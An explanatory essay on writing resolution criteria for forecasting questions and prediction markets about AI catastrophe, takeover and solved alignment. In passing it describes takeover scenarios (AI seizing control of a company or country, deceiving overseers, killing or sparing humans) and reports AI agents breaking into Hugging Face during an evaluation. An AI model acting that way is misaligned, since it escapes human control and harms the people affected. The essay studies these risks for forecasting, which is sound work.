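# Writing resolution criteria for forecasting questions whose answer may depend on AI takeover

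## How forecasting questions are settled, and what an AI takeover would disrupt

A forecasting question comes with a written rule for settling it. Forecasters answer with probabilities. Later, someone applies the rule, and the forecasters who came closest get the credit. Metaculus, a forecasting website, hosts such questions on science, health, geopolitics and AI. Some questions on sites like this are directly about an AI catastrophe, and many more are about ordinary subjects but run for decades.

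A question's resolution criteria are the written rule that specifies which outcomes make it resolve yes, no or to a given value. The resolver is the person, panel, platform or AI system that applies the rule. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, could make the rule's meaning unclear, kill or disempower the resolver, and make the credit worthless.

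### From draft to resolution

Writing clear resolution criteria is harder than it looks. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear how the bet should resolve, because its terms did not define "regularly" selling something or what counts as a restaurant. An arbiter eventually had to define them.

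Metaculus tries to catch such problems before a question opens. Any user can submit a draft, and moderators review it, ask for changes and publish the ones that pass. The finished page has a title, some background, the resolution criteria and often fine print for the details. The background almost never affects how the question is resolved. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, since people who enter a forecast agree to be scored by that text. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* says the headline should claim neither more nor less than the criteria. This matters because more people see the headline than read the fine print.

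Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* require question writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source (with a fallback if that source stops publishing) and work out how the question should resolve in edge cases. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle. It also uses a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which a question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look ahead and say definitely whether the outcome met the criteria. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as one example of a question that has trouble passing this test.

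The usual remedy for a vague question is operationalization, which means replacing it with one that has observable criteria. Metaculus rejects "When will the United States collapse?" and suggests forecasting the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The substitute is much clearer, but it is a different question. It also depends on a report published by Freedom House, which has its headquarters in Washington and might well shut down in a real collapse.

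A question opens on one date and stops taking forecasts on its closing date. The listed resolution date is only an estimate of when people will know the answer. Metaculus' administrators then resolve the question. For a few high-impact questions, the criteria instead assign this to a named person or group, called a Resolution Council. If nobody can establish what happened, the question resolves Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't determine the answer, or events have overturned one of its assumptions, the administrators annul it. Metaculus has distinguished these two outcomes since April 2023 and doesn't score forecasters in either case. More generally, cancelling a question without an answer is called annulment, often written N/A.

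Metaculus also warns against lopsided questions, which have a clear way to resolve yes but no clear way to resolve no. Such a question can only resolve yes or be annulled, so a forecaster who expects a no gains nothing by predicting it.

### Scores on Metaculus

Metaculus takes probabilities directly from its users and publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. To reward forecasters, it needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The obvious formula gives each forecaster the probability they had placed on what happened, so an 80% forecast that came true would score 0.8.

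Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die roll to show that scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome rewards exaggeration. A fair die has a one in six chance, about 17%, of landing on six. A forecaster who honestly reports that chance scores 0.72 on average, while one who reports 5% scores 0.80.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The one underneath all of Metaculus' scores is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0 and anything less scores below 0. On the die, the 5% forecast now averages −0.54 and the honest one −0.45, which is better. The same holds for any event. Someone who believes the probability is p, and reports q, expects a score of

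p · ln(q) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

and this sum is largest when q equals p. (Its derivative with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only there.) The result needs both halves of the sum. The forecaster has to expect a score if the event happens and also a score if it doesn't.

The logarithmic score heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong. A forecaster who gave 1% to something that then happens scores −4.6, and one who gave it 0.1%, the lowest forecast Metaculus accepts on a yes-or-no question, scores −6.9. The main alternative is the Brier score, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, defines as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is also proper, but it gives those two forecasters nearly the same penalty, 0.980 and 0.998. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score because it is more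 sensitive at probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and Metaculus wants to forecast consequential events in those ranges. Many people's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe fall there.

A proper scoring rule for single questions doesn't guarantee an incentive to forecast honestly across a whole platform. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proved that the rule on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, was not proper. It also found that Metaculus tournaments, which paid only the top few places, encouraged forecasters to distort their probabilities to improve their chances of winning money. In March 2024 Metaculus introduced a new formula that divides the prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score. Metaculus calls it "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions.

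### Prices on Manifold

Manifold is a prediction market, a site where users trade shares that pay out if an event happens. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, anyone can open a market on any subject, and whoever opens it normally resolves it, using their own judgement. Users trade with mana, play money that they cannot turn into cash. Manifold also ran a sweepstakes format, but had shut it down and returned to play money by March 2025.

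Traders on Manifold don't have to state a probability, because the market price supplies one. A yes share pays 1 mana if the market resolves yes and nothing if it resolves no. If the price is 0.50 and a trader believes the true chance is 60%, each share is worth 0.60 on average to that trader, who expects to gain 0.10 per share by buying. Buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% bets on no and pushes it down. The price stops moving when no one with mana to spare expects to gain from another trade, and observers can then read it as the market's probability. They should be careful when a market has little mana behind it, since a single large bet can shift the price a long way.

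The argument also assumes that the winners get paid. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that prediction markets can deal only in observable events, because otherwise there is no way to decide on a payout. If a market resolves N/A, Manifold returns the traders' mana and takes back any profit from shares they sold earlier. Only moderators and staff can resolve a market N/A, and Manifold tells creators not to plan on it.

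### Surveys

In a survey, a researcher asks for a probability and records the answer, but nobody settles the question afterwards. Metaculus distinguishes its questions from opinion polls because a poll often has no single right answer and its respondents don't build up a track record. A survey about the effects of AI does have a right answer in principle, but nobody scores the responses against it.

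The same applies to the probabilities of disaster that AI researchers state in public, known as p(doom). *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) reports two. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years was above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a range of 10% to 25%. Amodei's range, as Wright reports it, has no deadline, so it is hard to tell whether the two men disagree.

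Settlement is useful partly because it reveals forecasters' errors. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems) that year. By November, AI had solved one. A single miss proves little, since things with a 5% chance do happen, but Alexander adds that such forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Readers can allow for that in these forecasters' next AI forecast, but they can't correct p(doom) figures in the same way because none has ever been settled.

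### What a takeover would break

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical AI system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Alignment is an AI system's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and a misaligned system tends to act against those intentions. An AI takeover is AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Many writers use "loss of control" to mean roughly the same thing, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) observes that the phrase typically refers to takeover by capable, misaligned AI. Besides extinction, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) mentions dystopias and the complete marginalization of humanity as possible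 outcomes.

The question "Will disease X be cured by 2040?" doesn't mention AI. But if Hubinger's figure is right, there is a more than 10% chance that everyone will be dead before its deadline. That chance doesn't include futures in which AI takes over and people survive.

The question writer probably imagined a laboratory finding a drug, a regulator approving it and patients recovering. If AI systems take over in 2035, they might work out a cure and never give it to anyone, or cure every patient without seeking regulatory approval. Everyone might also be dead, leaving no patients to cure. If the writer defined "cured" as approval by a national regulator, the question resolves no in all three cases, even the one where every patient is healthy. If the writer chose "no new human cases for twelve months", it resolves yes both when the systems treat everyone and when everyone is dead. Either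 wording could pass an ordinary review today. Metaculus advises question writers to specify what should happen if an assumption behind the question fails, but concedes that this is difficult because they can't foresee every case.

Better wording would settle what counts as yes, but someone would still have to check whether it happened. "No new human cases for twelve months" passes the clairvoyance test even in a world without humans, since a clairvoyant could see that nobody is ill. In that world, however, Metaculus would have no administrators left to resolve the question. Manifold lets moderators step in when a market's creator is inactive, but they would be dead too. If some people survived, they might not do much better if the AI systems ran the hospitals and kept the records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility that more capable misaligned systems could systematically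 deceive their users, developers and overseers, and a resolver who relies on published statistics would be easy to deceive.

A question about the takeover itself is lopsided in the opposite direction from the questions Metaculus warns against. "Will AI take over by 2040?" can easily resolve no, but in the worst cases it cannot resolve yes.

An AI takeover could also reduce the value of the rewards for forecasting. Metaculus offers scores, medals and sometimes prize money, and Manifold offers mana. These are useless to forecasters who have died, and may be of little use to survivors if AI systems control the economy. This gives us less reason to trust forecasts even while everyone is alive and the website works, because forecasters decide what to report now based on the rewards they expect later. The logarithmic score favours honesty only if forecasters care about their score in every outcome.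 Similarly, the trader who buys at 0.50 expects a profit of 0.10 only if a win is worth the same in every future where it happens. Forecasters motivated by rewards therefore have a reason to leave takeover out of their calculations.

Survey respondents don't have that reason, since no one was going to pay them, and no one has to resolve their answers in 2040. But they do need to know what the question means. If a survey about disease X doesn't specify whether a cure that no patient receives counts, two respondents who agree about everything that will happen can still give different numbers.

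## Defining the catastrophe: deaths, causes and loss of control

Most forecasting questions about an AI catastrophe set a threshold for deaths, such as a 10% fall in the world's population, and add a test for whether AI caused them. Question writers like death tolls because people can observe them. But two forecasters who expect the same events may disagree about whether AI "caused" them, and AI systems could take over without killing anyone.

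### How many people have to die

Questions on Metaculus use four main thresholds. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, chose a fall of at least 10% within five years, or about 800 million people out of eight billion. That question belongs to the Ragnarök series of Metaculus questions about global catastrophes. Another part of the series covers a 95% fall, which would leave about 400 million people. lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, used a threshold of 5,000 survivors. jzima (2017) asked about complete extinction.

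The 10% threshold is the easiest to check, because about nine in ten people would survive to count the deaths. It also covers disasters that humanity would survive. But it misses slow declines. A population shrinking by 2% a year would fall by only 9.6% in any five-year period, which is below the threshold, but by 64% over fifty years. If an AI system harmed nobody but prevented all births, the five-year decline would also stay under 10% for decades, because fewer than 1% of people die in a normal year.

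Even a "fall" in population can be unclear. In the Manifold market *Will climate change decimate humans before 2070?*, the creator agreed to count a 10% decline caused by lower fertility. A trader then asked whether the population must shrink or only end up 10% below projections.

A 95% fall in population is closer to what people mean by the end of civilization, though 400 million survivors might well rebuild. In the Ragnarök series, the fall can take up to 25 years. A forecaster who expects AI to kill 90% of humanity has to answer no to a question with a 95% threshold.

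The limit of 5,000 is a stand-in for extinction that the Forecasting Research Institute used in a tournament on existential risk. It has some basis in biology, since the median published estimate of the minimum population that can survive in the wild, across many species, is 4,169. People with gene editing might manage with fewer. The limit also means the resolver doesn't have to prove that nobody is left in a bunker. If AI systems kept 3,000 people in a reserve, lbiii's question could resolve yes, but jzima's could not because it requires strict extinction. Neither question could resolve yes if the reserve held 6,000 people.

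How much the choice of threshold matters depends on how widely the death tolls of AI disasters would vary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to cause human extinction, commented on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* that in most cases where AI kills that many, it kills everyone. If so, the 5%, 10% and 95% thresholds should all get nearly the same probability. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* argues that AI disasters will probably follow a power law, as plagues and wars do, with many small ones and a few enormous ones. In that case, the probability should fall considerably with each higher threshold.

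### Multiplying the Ragnarök questions

The Ragnarök series arrives at a probability of AI catastrophe in steps. Forecasters first estimate the chance of a 10% fall by 2100 from any cause. They then estimate the chance that AI is responsible, given that such a fall occurs. In early 2025 the medians were 33% and 40%, which multiply to

0.33 × 0.40 = 0.132

or about a 13% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Forecasters also gave a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would cut the population by 95% or more. That makes 0.132 × 0.50 = 0.066, or about 7%.

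The forecasters behind the 13% disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 14% to 52% for the chance of a catastrophe and from 15% to 75% for AI's share of it. Multiplying the low ends gives 2%, and multiplying the high ends gives 39%.

By October 2025, Tamay's question stood at 35%, AI's share had dropped to 27%, and the chance of a 95% fall after an AI catastrophe to 30%. Their product was 2.8%, less than half its value at the start of the year. By June 2026, AI's share had dropped again, to 25%, and 468 people had forecast on that part of Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*.

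Forecasts like these should be lower for worse catastrophes, and in late 2025 they were. The Ragnarök questions implied a 2.8% chance of AI cutting the population by 95%. The forecast was 2% on lbiii's question about AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people, and 1% on jzima's question about extinction from any cause.

These forecasts have not always been so consistent. In early 2025, forecasters on will_aldred's (2024) question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* gave a 7% chance of extinction, while lbiii's question was at 2%. If AI would be the cause of any extinction in those five years, the two figures are consistent only if AGI had less than a 29% chance (2 divided by 7) of arriving in time. But forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold then gave AGI about a 50% chance or more of arriving before 2030. By October 2025 the 7% had fallen to 2%, which removed most of the conflict.

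*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay written after the tournament's results came out in July 2023, reports a wider gap. Metaculus gave extinction by 2100 a 0.3% chance, while the Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance of a population fall of more than 95%. Humanity could recover from such a fall, but both figures can be right only if extinction follows at most one such collapse in forty. On a nearly equivalent Metaculus question, forecasters in November 2025 gave a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years of the population dropping below 400 million. The essay also reports that the 12.16% figure drops to 3.66% when forecasters with good track records are given more weight.

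Different people answer each question, so possibly no one holds the combination of views that the medians imply. A median or mean can also hide a split among forecasters. By January 2025, 44 people had forecast on lbiii's Metaculus question, with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. At least half of them thought AI would almost certainly not do this, and a minority thought it quite likely.

Some Manifold markets have contradicted each other more plainly. The user Scrooge McDuck runs a series of markets on whether an AI disaster will kill at least a given number of people, such as 100 or 1,000. In early 2025, the markets with a 2029 deadline gave 55% for 1,000 deaths and 56% for 10,000. These can't both be right, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people has also killed 1,000. A trader could have bought yes on 1,000 deaths for 0.55 and no on 10,000 for 0.44, paying 0.99 in total for a return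 of at least 1. But that is a sure gain of only 1%, paid years later, and fewer than 15 people had traded in either market.

Among the markets with a 2040 deadline, the probabilities fell as the death toll rose, as they should. In or before March 2025, Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* listed them at 78% for 100 deaths, 60% for 1,000, 25% for a million and 7% for a billion. These figures seem closer to Scrooge McDuck's picture than to Yudkowsky's, although small markets are weak evidence about what future disasters will look like, and traders have reasons to underprice the largest ones.

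### Whether AI was the cause

A question about AI catastrophe needs a criterion for cause as well as a death toll. The Ragnarök series counts a catastrophe as an AI failure if it results "principally" from the deployment of AI systems, so a resolver has to weigh AI against every other cause. Suppose two governments go to war over an island and their autonomous weapons kill a billion people. Sensible resolvers could disagree about whether the principal cause was the governments' decision to fight or the AI systems that chose the targets.

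The question lbiii posted comes from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), which required only that AI be "a proximate cause" of the fall below 5,000. The fine print on Metaculus defines proximate cause with a "but for" test. A catastrophe counts if it would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without substantial AI involvement within the year before it.

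This is more precise, but it is both too broad and too narrow. Once AI systems run power grids, hospitals and armies, very few large events would have happened in the same way without them, so a nuclear war that two presidents chose to fight might pass the test. On the other hand, suppose an AI system releases a lethal virus a week before a terrorist group was going to release the same one. Everyone would still have died without the AI system, so the event fails the test even though AI killed them. The one-year limit also excludes a catastrophe in which an AI system designs a pathogen in 2040 and someone releases it in 2043 without any more help from AI.

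Other questions are meant to separate malfunction from misuse. Two Metaculus questions about AI malfunctions before 2032 require the system to behave unexpectedly, and exclude disasters that a human ordered or that resulted from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. Scrooge McDuck's markets require the AI to have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poorly judged. They exclude cases where the system correctly followed orders from someone with the authority to give them.

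Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* at least a million deaths is stricter because it excludes incidents in which the operators knew of the risk and ignored it. Read literally, this could rule out the takeover that the market is about. If one of Anthropic's systems killed millions of people, it would be hard to argue that the operators hadn't known of the risk, since Amodei has publicly stated his p(doom), but whether they had ignored it would be debatable.

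These choices affect market prices. In early 2025, a Manifold market on whether AI would cause a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030 stood at 32%. At about the same time, Scrooge McDuck's market on a million deaths stood at 25%, even though its deadline was ten years later. Only the first market covered misuse and economic damage.

Economic damage needs its own definition. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention in early 2025, technology companies lost roughly $1 trillion in market value. Manifold had a market on whether an AI disaster would do $1 trillion of damage before 2070. Its creator surely wasn't thinking of stock market losses, but the criteria did not explicitly exclude them.

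The MIT AI Risk Initiative's Manifold market *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* uses blame rather than causation as its criterion. In December 2025 its creator confirmed that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars would accumulate toward the total even if the cars were safer than human drivers. The market could therefore resolve yes because of a technology that had saved lives overall.

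All these tests depend on people being able to identify which AI system acted. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* covers cases where that is difficult. If another AI built the decisive system, or the system improved itself, responsibility goes to whoever made the last human-designed system in the chain. If someone adapted an earlier model, responsibility goes to the maker of the final version, not the maker of the original. If several systems jointly cause extinction, every organization whose system was a necessary contributor counts as responsible.

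The first two rules can conflict. Suppose one company's AI system takes another company's freely available model and retrains it without human help, and the resulting model kills everyone. The rule for AI-built systems leads back to a human-designed model, but there are two in this chain. The rule for adapted models leads to the maker of the final version, which is an AI system and not an organization. The third rule fails if two systems attack at once and either attack would have been enough to cause the catastrophe. Neither system was necessary, so the market has nobody to resolve to.

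### Takeover without mass death

If an AI takeover kills no one, there are no deaths to apply these tests to, and questions with a death threshold resolve no, however complete the loss of control.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this difficulty in a 2023 study of why people disagree about AI risk, reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The study asked participants about existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse meant that the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years. Either had to begin before 2100. This gave participants a definite outcome to consider, but nobody could confirm a collapse until a million years had passed.

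In an online discussion of the study, the institute's staff explained their choice of definition. They had wanted to stay close to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. But after several interviews with experts, they had not found satisfying resolution criteria for "unrecoverable dystopia", and criteria for the destruction of long-term potential were even harder to write. Their advisers from the worried side of the debate thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

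A commenter in that discussion disagreed and estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe to expect from AI takeover. The commenter expected the economy to grow enormously after a takeover, and whoever was in power to keep some humans around. The comment described several such scenarios. AI systems might kill billions of people while seizing control, then leave the survivors a billionth of all resources, which would be enough to support a very large population. They might gain control of an AI company, ally with a powerful country and gradually come to run it, without ever having a reason to kill people on a large scale. They might obtain legal rights and outcompete humans for wealth and power. Or they might kill all but a few hundred thousand people, freeze some of them, and restore a human population later. The population would then fall below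 a million, but it wouldn't stay there for a million years.

The institute had some evidence to the contrary, because it had also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% among participants worried about AI and 1% among the sceptics. The worried participants, at least, expected a takeover to kill a great many people. But the forecasts don't show how much probability these participants would have added for takeovers that killed few people.

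The commenter proposed asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The staff thought this was a helpful direction and said the main thing to define was AI control of resources and power. The proposal has an important advantage over a death toll because it applies to a takeover in which everyone lives. Its weakness is that it depends on what AI systems could do, which a resolver can't test, rather than on what they have done. It would also count AI systems that people had deliberately put in charge and were glad to have there.

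The commenter therefore added a second condition: either nobody intended these systems to be humanity's successors, or somebody did and the systems turned out to be importantly misaligned. They would count as misaligned if the people who appointed them would later think it would have been much better to appoint better-aligned systems or to keep control. The commenter regretted needing such complicated wording. The test also relies on the later judgement of people who are by then living under the systems they are judging.

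McCaslin and colleagues tried to find signs of lost control that a resolver could look up. Their question on "administrative disempowerment" resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things. These include preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election, stopping more than 3% of residents from travelling for three months, and cutting at least 1% of the population off from their money for a year.

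Statistics could settle most of this, but the conditions are a poor measure of who is in control. McCaslin and colleagues note that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 for reasons linked to possible financial crime, which is more than one account for every hundred people in the country. If a bank's software had made those decisions and the freezes had lasted a year, the question might well have resolved yes, even though human managers could have switched the software off at any time. The question could also resolve no after an AI takeover, if the AI systems let everyone vote, travel and spend as they pleased.

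### Four hard cases

Suppose that in 2060 ten billion people live long and comfortable lives. They hold elections, but AI systems make every important decision and would ignore any result they disliked. This scenario meets no death threshold. The economy is huge, so it hasn't collapsed, and nobody is locked out of an account. The institute's study also covered a wider range of bad outcomes, including very low self-reported well-being, but these people report that they are happy. The commenter's first condition is met because the systems could easily kill everyone. The second depends on whether people ever agreed to the arrangement, and the commenter accepted that some would not think the peaceful versions so bad. If the systems took control against people's wishes, this is an AI takeover even if people were later content. A question writer who wants to include it has to ask about control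 directly and accept that resolvers will sometimes disagree.

Counting biological humans gives the opposite error if people upload their minds to computers. Suppose AI makes this possible and by 2090 everyone has chosen to do it. No biological humans remain, and this would not have happened without AI. Unless the criteria define "human", a literal resolver could declare humanity extinct even though the uploaded people still exist. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* avoids this by including any non-biological successors that humans voluntarily turned into. The commenter on the institute's study likewise counted successors that humanity had chosen. "Voluntarily" is then hard to judge, since an AI system with the goal of eliminating biological humans might be able to persuade them to upload.

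An engineered pandemic is the hardest case for the tests of cause, because people and AI both contribute. A trader asked Scrooge McDuck whether his markets would count a pandemic that killed over ten million people after a virology laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen. He hadn't decided, but he would treat an obvious blunder by the laboratory's staff, or a poor safety record, as evidence against blaming AI. Evidence that the pathogen was so infectious and deadly because of AI's work would count in favour. Yudkowsky raised the same problem when he suggested that people using AI to build a pandemic was the most likely way for AI to kill half a billion people without killing everyone, and asked, "Would that even count?"

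Questions differ on whether deaths from human misuse of AI count. Manifold's question on whether AI will cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 deaths excludes a disaster in which AI served only as a research assistant, includes one in which a human gave the instruction and AI did the planning, and resolves N/A for anything in between. McCaslin and colleagues' question about AI killing more than a million people requires a panel to find that no human in nominal control of the system intended the deaths, so a deliberate attack would not count. On the market about responsible organizations, the company that built the AI would count as responsible unless the AI's part had been trivial. Question writers can easily remove the ambiguity by stating whether misuse counts, and those interested in takeover should probably exclude it. A low probability on a question that excludes misuse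 would not show that the risk of people using AI to cause a pandemic is low.

The fourth case has already happened. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR described the incident in an investigation that August. It was not a takeover, and it would not meet any threshold based on deaths. Even with a lower threshold, the tests of cause would be awkward to apply. Metaculus excludes negligence from its definition of a malfunction, so the incident would qualify only if OpenAI had monitored its agents properly. The market on rogue AI requires behaviour that operators could not reasonably have predicted, but OpenAI might have predicted some hacking because it had given the agents hacking tasks.

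McCaslin and colleagues came closer with a question about power-seeking behaviour. It resolves yes if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI system costing more than $5 million after it takes one of several listed actions, including hacking and infiltrating key systems. The break-in counts as hacking, but the wording leaves it unclear whether a developer has disabled the system if it stops the agents involved and keeps using the model they all ran on.

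## Defining what it means for alignment to be solved

Some forecasting questions are about whether researchers will solve alignment before any AI system can take over. Criteria for this are even harder to write than criteria for a takeover, because a takeover is an event and a question can at least describe the world after it. A solution to alignment would mean that AI systems keep behaving as people intend, including in situations that haven't come up yet, and no resolver can observe that directly. Question writers have instead used expert opinion, the eventual outcome, test results and the amount of research.

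### Expert agreement

One Metaculus question is whether the control problem will be solved before anyone creates "weak" AGI. The control problem is broader than alignment because it includes restricting what an AI system can do as well as giving it the right goals. Weak AGI is a single system that meets four fixed criteria, including passing a text-based Turing test. *AI safety and timelines*, a Metaculus essay from April 2022, interprets the question as whether people will consider the problem solved, which makes it a question about opinion.

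Forecasters then gave this a 10% chance. By autumn 2024 the figure was 1%, as listed beside Haifisch's question *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* It looks as if they had lost faith in alignment research, but the deadline had also moved. In April 2022 forecasters expected weak AGI in 2037, about 15 years away. In autumn 2024 they expected it in April 2028, about three and a half years away. If the chance of a solution in any given year had stayed the same, the 10% would have become

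1 − 0.9^(3.5/15) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4%. This is rough, since it treats the median date as certain, but the shorter deadline could explain most of the fall.

The question also resolves no if the solution arrives after weak AGI but before superintelligence, meaning AI that does every task at least as well as the best human, because the title sets the deadline at weak AGI. That deadline is probably too early for predicting disaster, since a system that can pass a Turing test may be far too weak to take over. This made little difference in 2022, when forecasters expected a gap of only about six months between AGI and superintelligence, and the Metaculus essay warned that anyone who put off alignment research until AGI arrived would have too little time. By November 2024 the median on casens' question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months* was 42 months. In October 2025 Metaculus showed 33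 months, with the middle half of the distribution running from 9 to 135. A team that solved the control problem two years after weak AGI might well be in time to prevent a takeover, but the question would still resolve no, so the 1% is not a forecast that alignment will fail with 99% probability.

Peter McCluskey wrote much fuller criteria for Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*. His market resolves one year after a Metaculus question on the arrival of AGI resolves, or it resolves N/A if AGI hasn't arrived by 2050. It resolves yes if at least 90% of the leading developers support a clear plan for keeping further AI development safe. McCluskey plans to find out whether they do by asking three leading AI systems, using a prompt he included in the criteria.

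The prompt defines a clear plan as one about as specific as the Manhattan Project's was a year before Hiroshima, or the Apollo program's two years before the moon landing. AI companies' safety assurances from 2024 would be too vague. A plan counts as safe only if at least two thirds of well-informed people agree that its benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and that delaying AI for more safety research probably wouldn't lower p(doom). The AI judges should interpret the prompt as people would have in March 2025, in case words change meaning. McCluskey will compare the AI systems' answers with what human experts are saying, and he expects p(doom) forecasts to be falling if the answer is yes. He has promised not to trade in the market, which stood at 35% in October 2025.

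These criteria are unusually careful, but they don't specify exactly whose beliefs count. If "developers" means companies, and there are fewer than ten leading ones, any one of them can keep agreement below 90%. If it means people, thousands of employees count and no company has a veto. The prompt also has the judges consider the beliefs of AIs that helped create the most capable AIs, but it doesn't specify whether a million copies of one model count once or a million times.

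A yes resolution also might not mean that alignment had been solved. A year before Hiroshima, nobody had tested an atomic bomb, so a plan only as specific as the bomb's was then could be a plan for solving alignment rather than a solution. The prompt focuses on AI causing large-scale death, so experts could agree on a plan that did nothing to prevent a bloodless takeover. Falling p(doom) forecasts would be poor confirmation if the forecasters had lowered them because they trusted the same experts.

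Agreement is also weak evidence that alignment is solved if the people who agree don't understand the problem. Field (2025) observes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that even experts are often sceptical of alignment research. An expert who thinks alignment was never a real problem will readily agree that nothing remains to be solved.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, included a check on this in a question about when a majority of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. The research organisation Ought built a forecasting competition around the question in 2020. Shah imagined talking every year to the 1,000 best-paid researchers in industry and the 1,000 most-cited in academia. For each one, he would record whether their work relates to AGI, whether they understand the safety community's main concerns, and whether they think there is an unsolved concern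 that people should solve before building superintelligence. The question resolves when the last two answers are yes for at least half of the researchers whose work relates to AGI.

A question about whether alignment is solved could borrow the check on understanding and count only experts who can explain what the problem was. The answer would still depend heavily on which experts were chosen. One participant in Ought's competition reported that researchers who train systems by trial and error with rewards often accepted the concerns, while researchers working on language mostly didn't understand them. Shah's question also resolves as "after 2100" both if superintelligence kills everyone before a majority forms and if AGI turns out to be perfectly benevolent and everyone realizes there was nothing to worry about. Shah's final forecast put 40% on "after 2100", and we can't tell how much of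 that was for disaster.

### A good outcome

In Yudkowsky's Manifold market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders bet on why things will have gone well, if they do. Its resolution doesn't depend on what experts think. An outcome is okay if it achieves at least 20% of the maximum attainable value and existing humans don't suffer death or any other awful fate. The maximum is the value humanity could have got from AI that correctly carried out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

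The advantage of an outcome standard is that it concerns what people ultimately care about. Even a brilliant alignment technique doesn't make the future okay if nobody uses it. But no resolver could measure whether an outcome reaches 20% of attainable value. The standard is also very demanding. If AI systems took 85% of the reachable galaxies for purposes of no value and left humanity the rest, the outcome would not count as okay, even though everyone alive might flourish for as long as they liked.

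The market also shows that a good outcome need not involve solving alignment. In a copy from March 2026, traders put 17% on the answer that something simple "just works", such as training a model on human data to be unfailingly nice. Another 15% went to ordinary alignment work being easier than Yudkowsky expects. But they also gave 7% to humanity preventing powerful AGI for long enough to find another path, 3% to an unalignable AGI that happens to want a universe full of cheerful life, 1.3% to a balance of power among competing AGIs and 1.1% to an exotic trick that works on an AGI nobody could otherwise align. Together, that is about 12% for futures that go well without anyone having solved the problem. (All these figures assume an okay outcome. They don't show how likely traders think one is.)

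Metaculus forecasts from April 2022 support the same conclusion. Forecasters gave a 59% chance that people would consider the future positive if superintelligence arrived, but only a 10% chance that the control problem would be solved before weak AGI. If superintelligence was nearly certain to arrive, these forecasts imply at least a 49% chance of a good future in which the control problem is solved after weak AGI or never. In November 2025, the community gave 11% to will_aldred's (2024) question *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* and about 2% to the companion question about extinction. Philosophical competence is only part of what people want from aligned AI, but forecasters evidently expected humanity to survive for five years after AGI with that part unsolved.

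The philosopher Joe Carlsmith keeps the outcome in his definition but adds conditions so that getting lucky or never building superintelligent agents doesn't count as solving alignment. In the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he requires that people build superintelligent agents, be able to use those agents' main abilities safely, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and avoid losing control to AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He says people have "avoided" the problem if they never build such agents, and "handled" it if they build them but can use them safely only for a narrow task such as mathematics.

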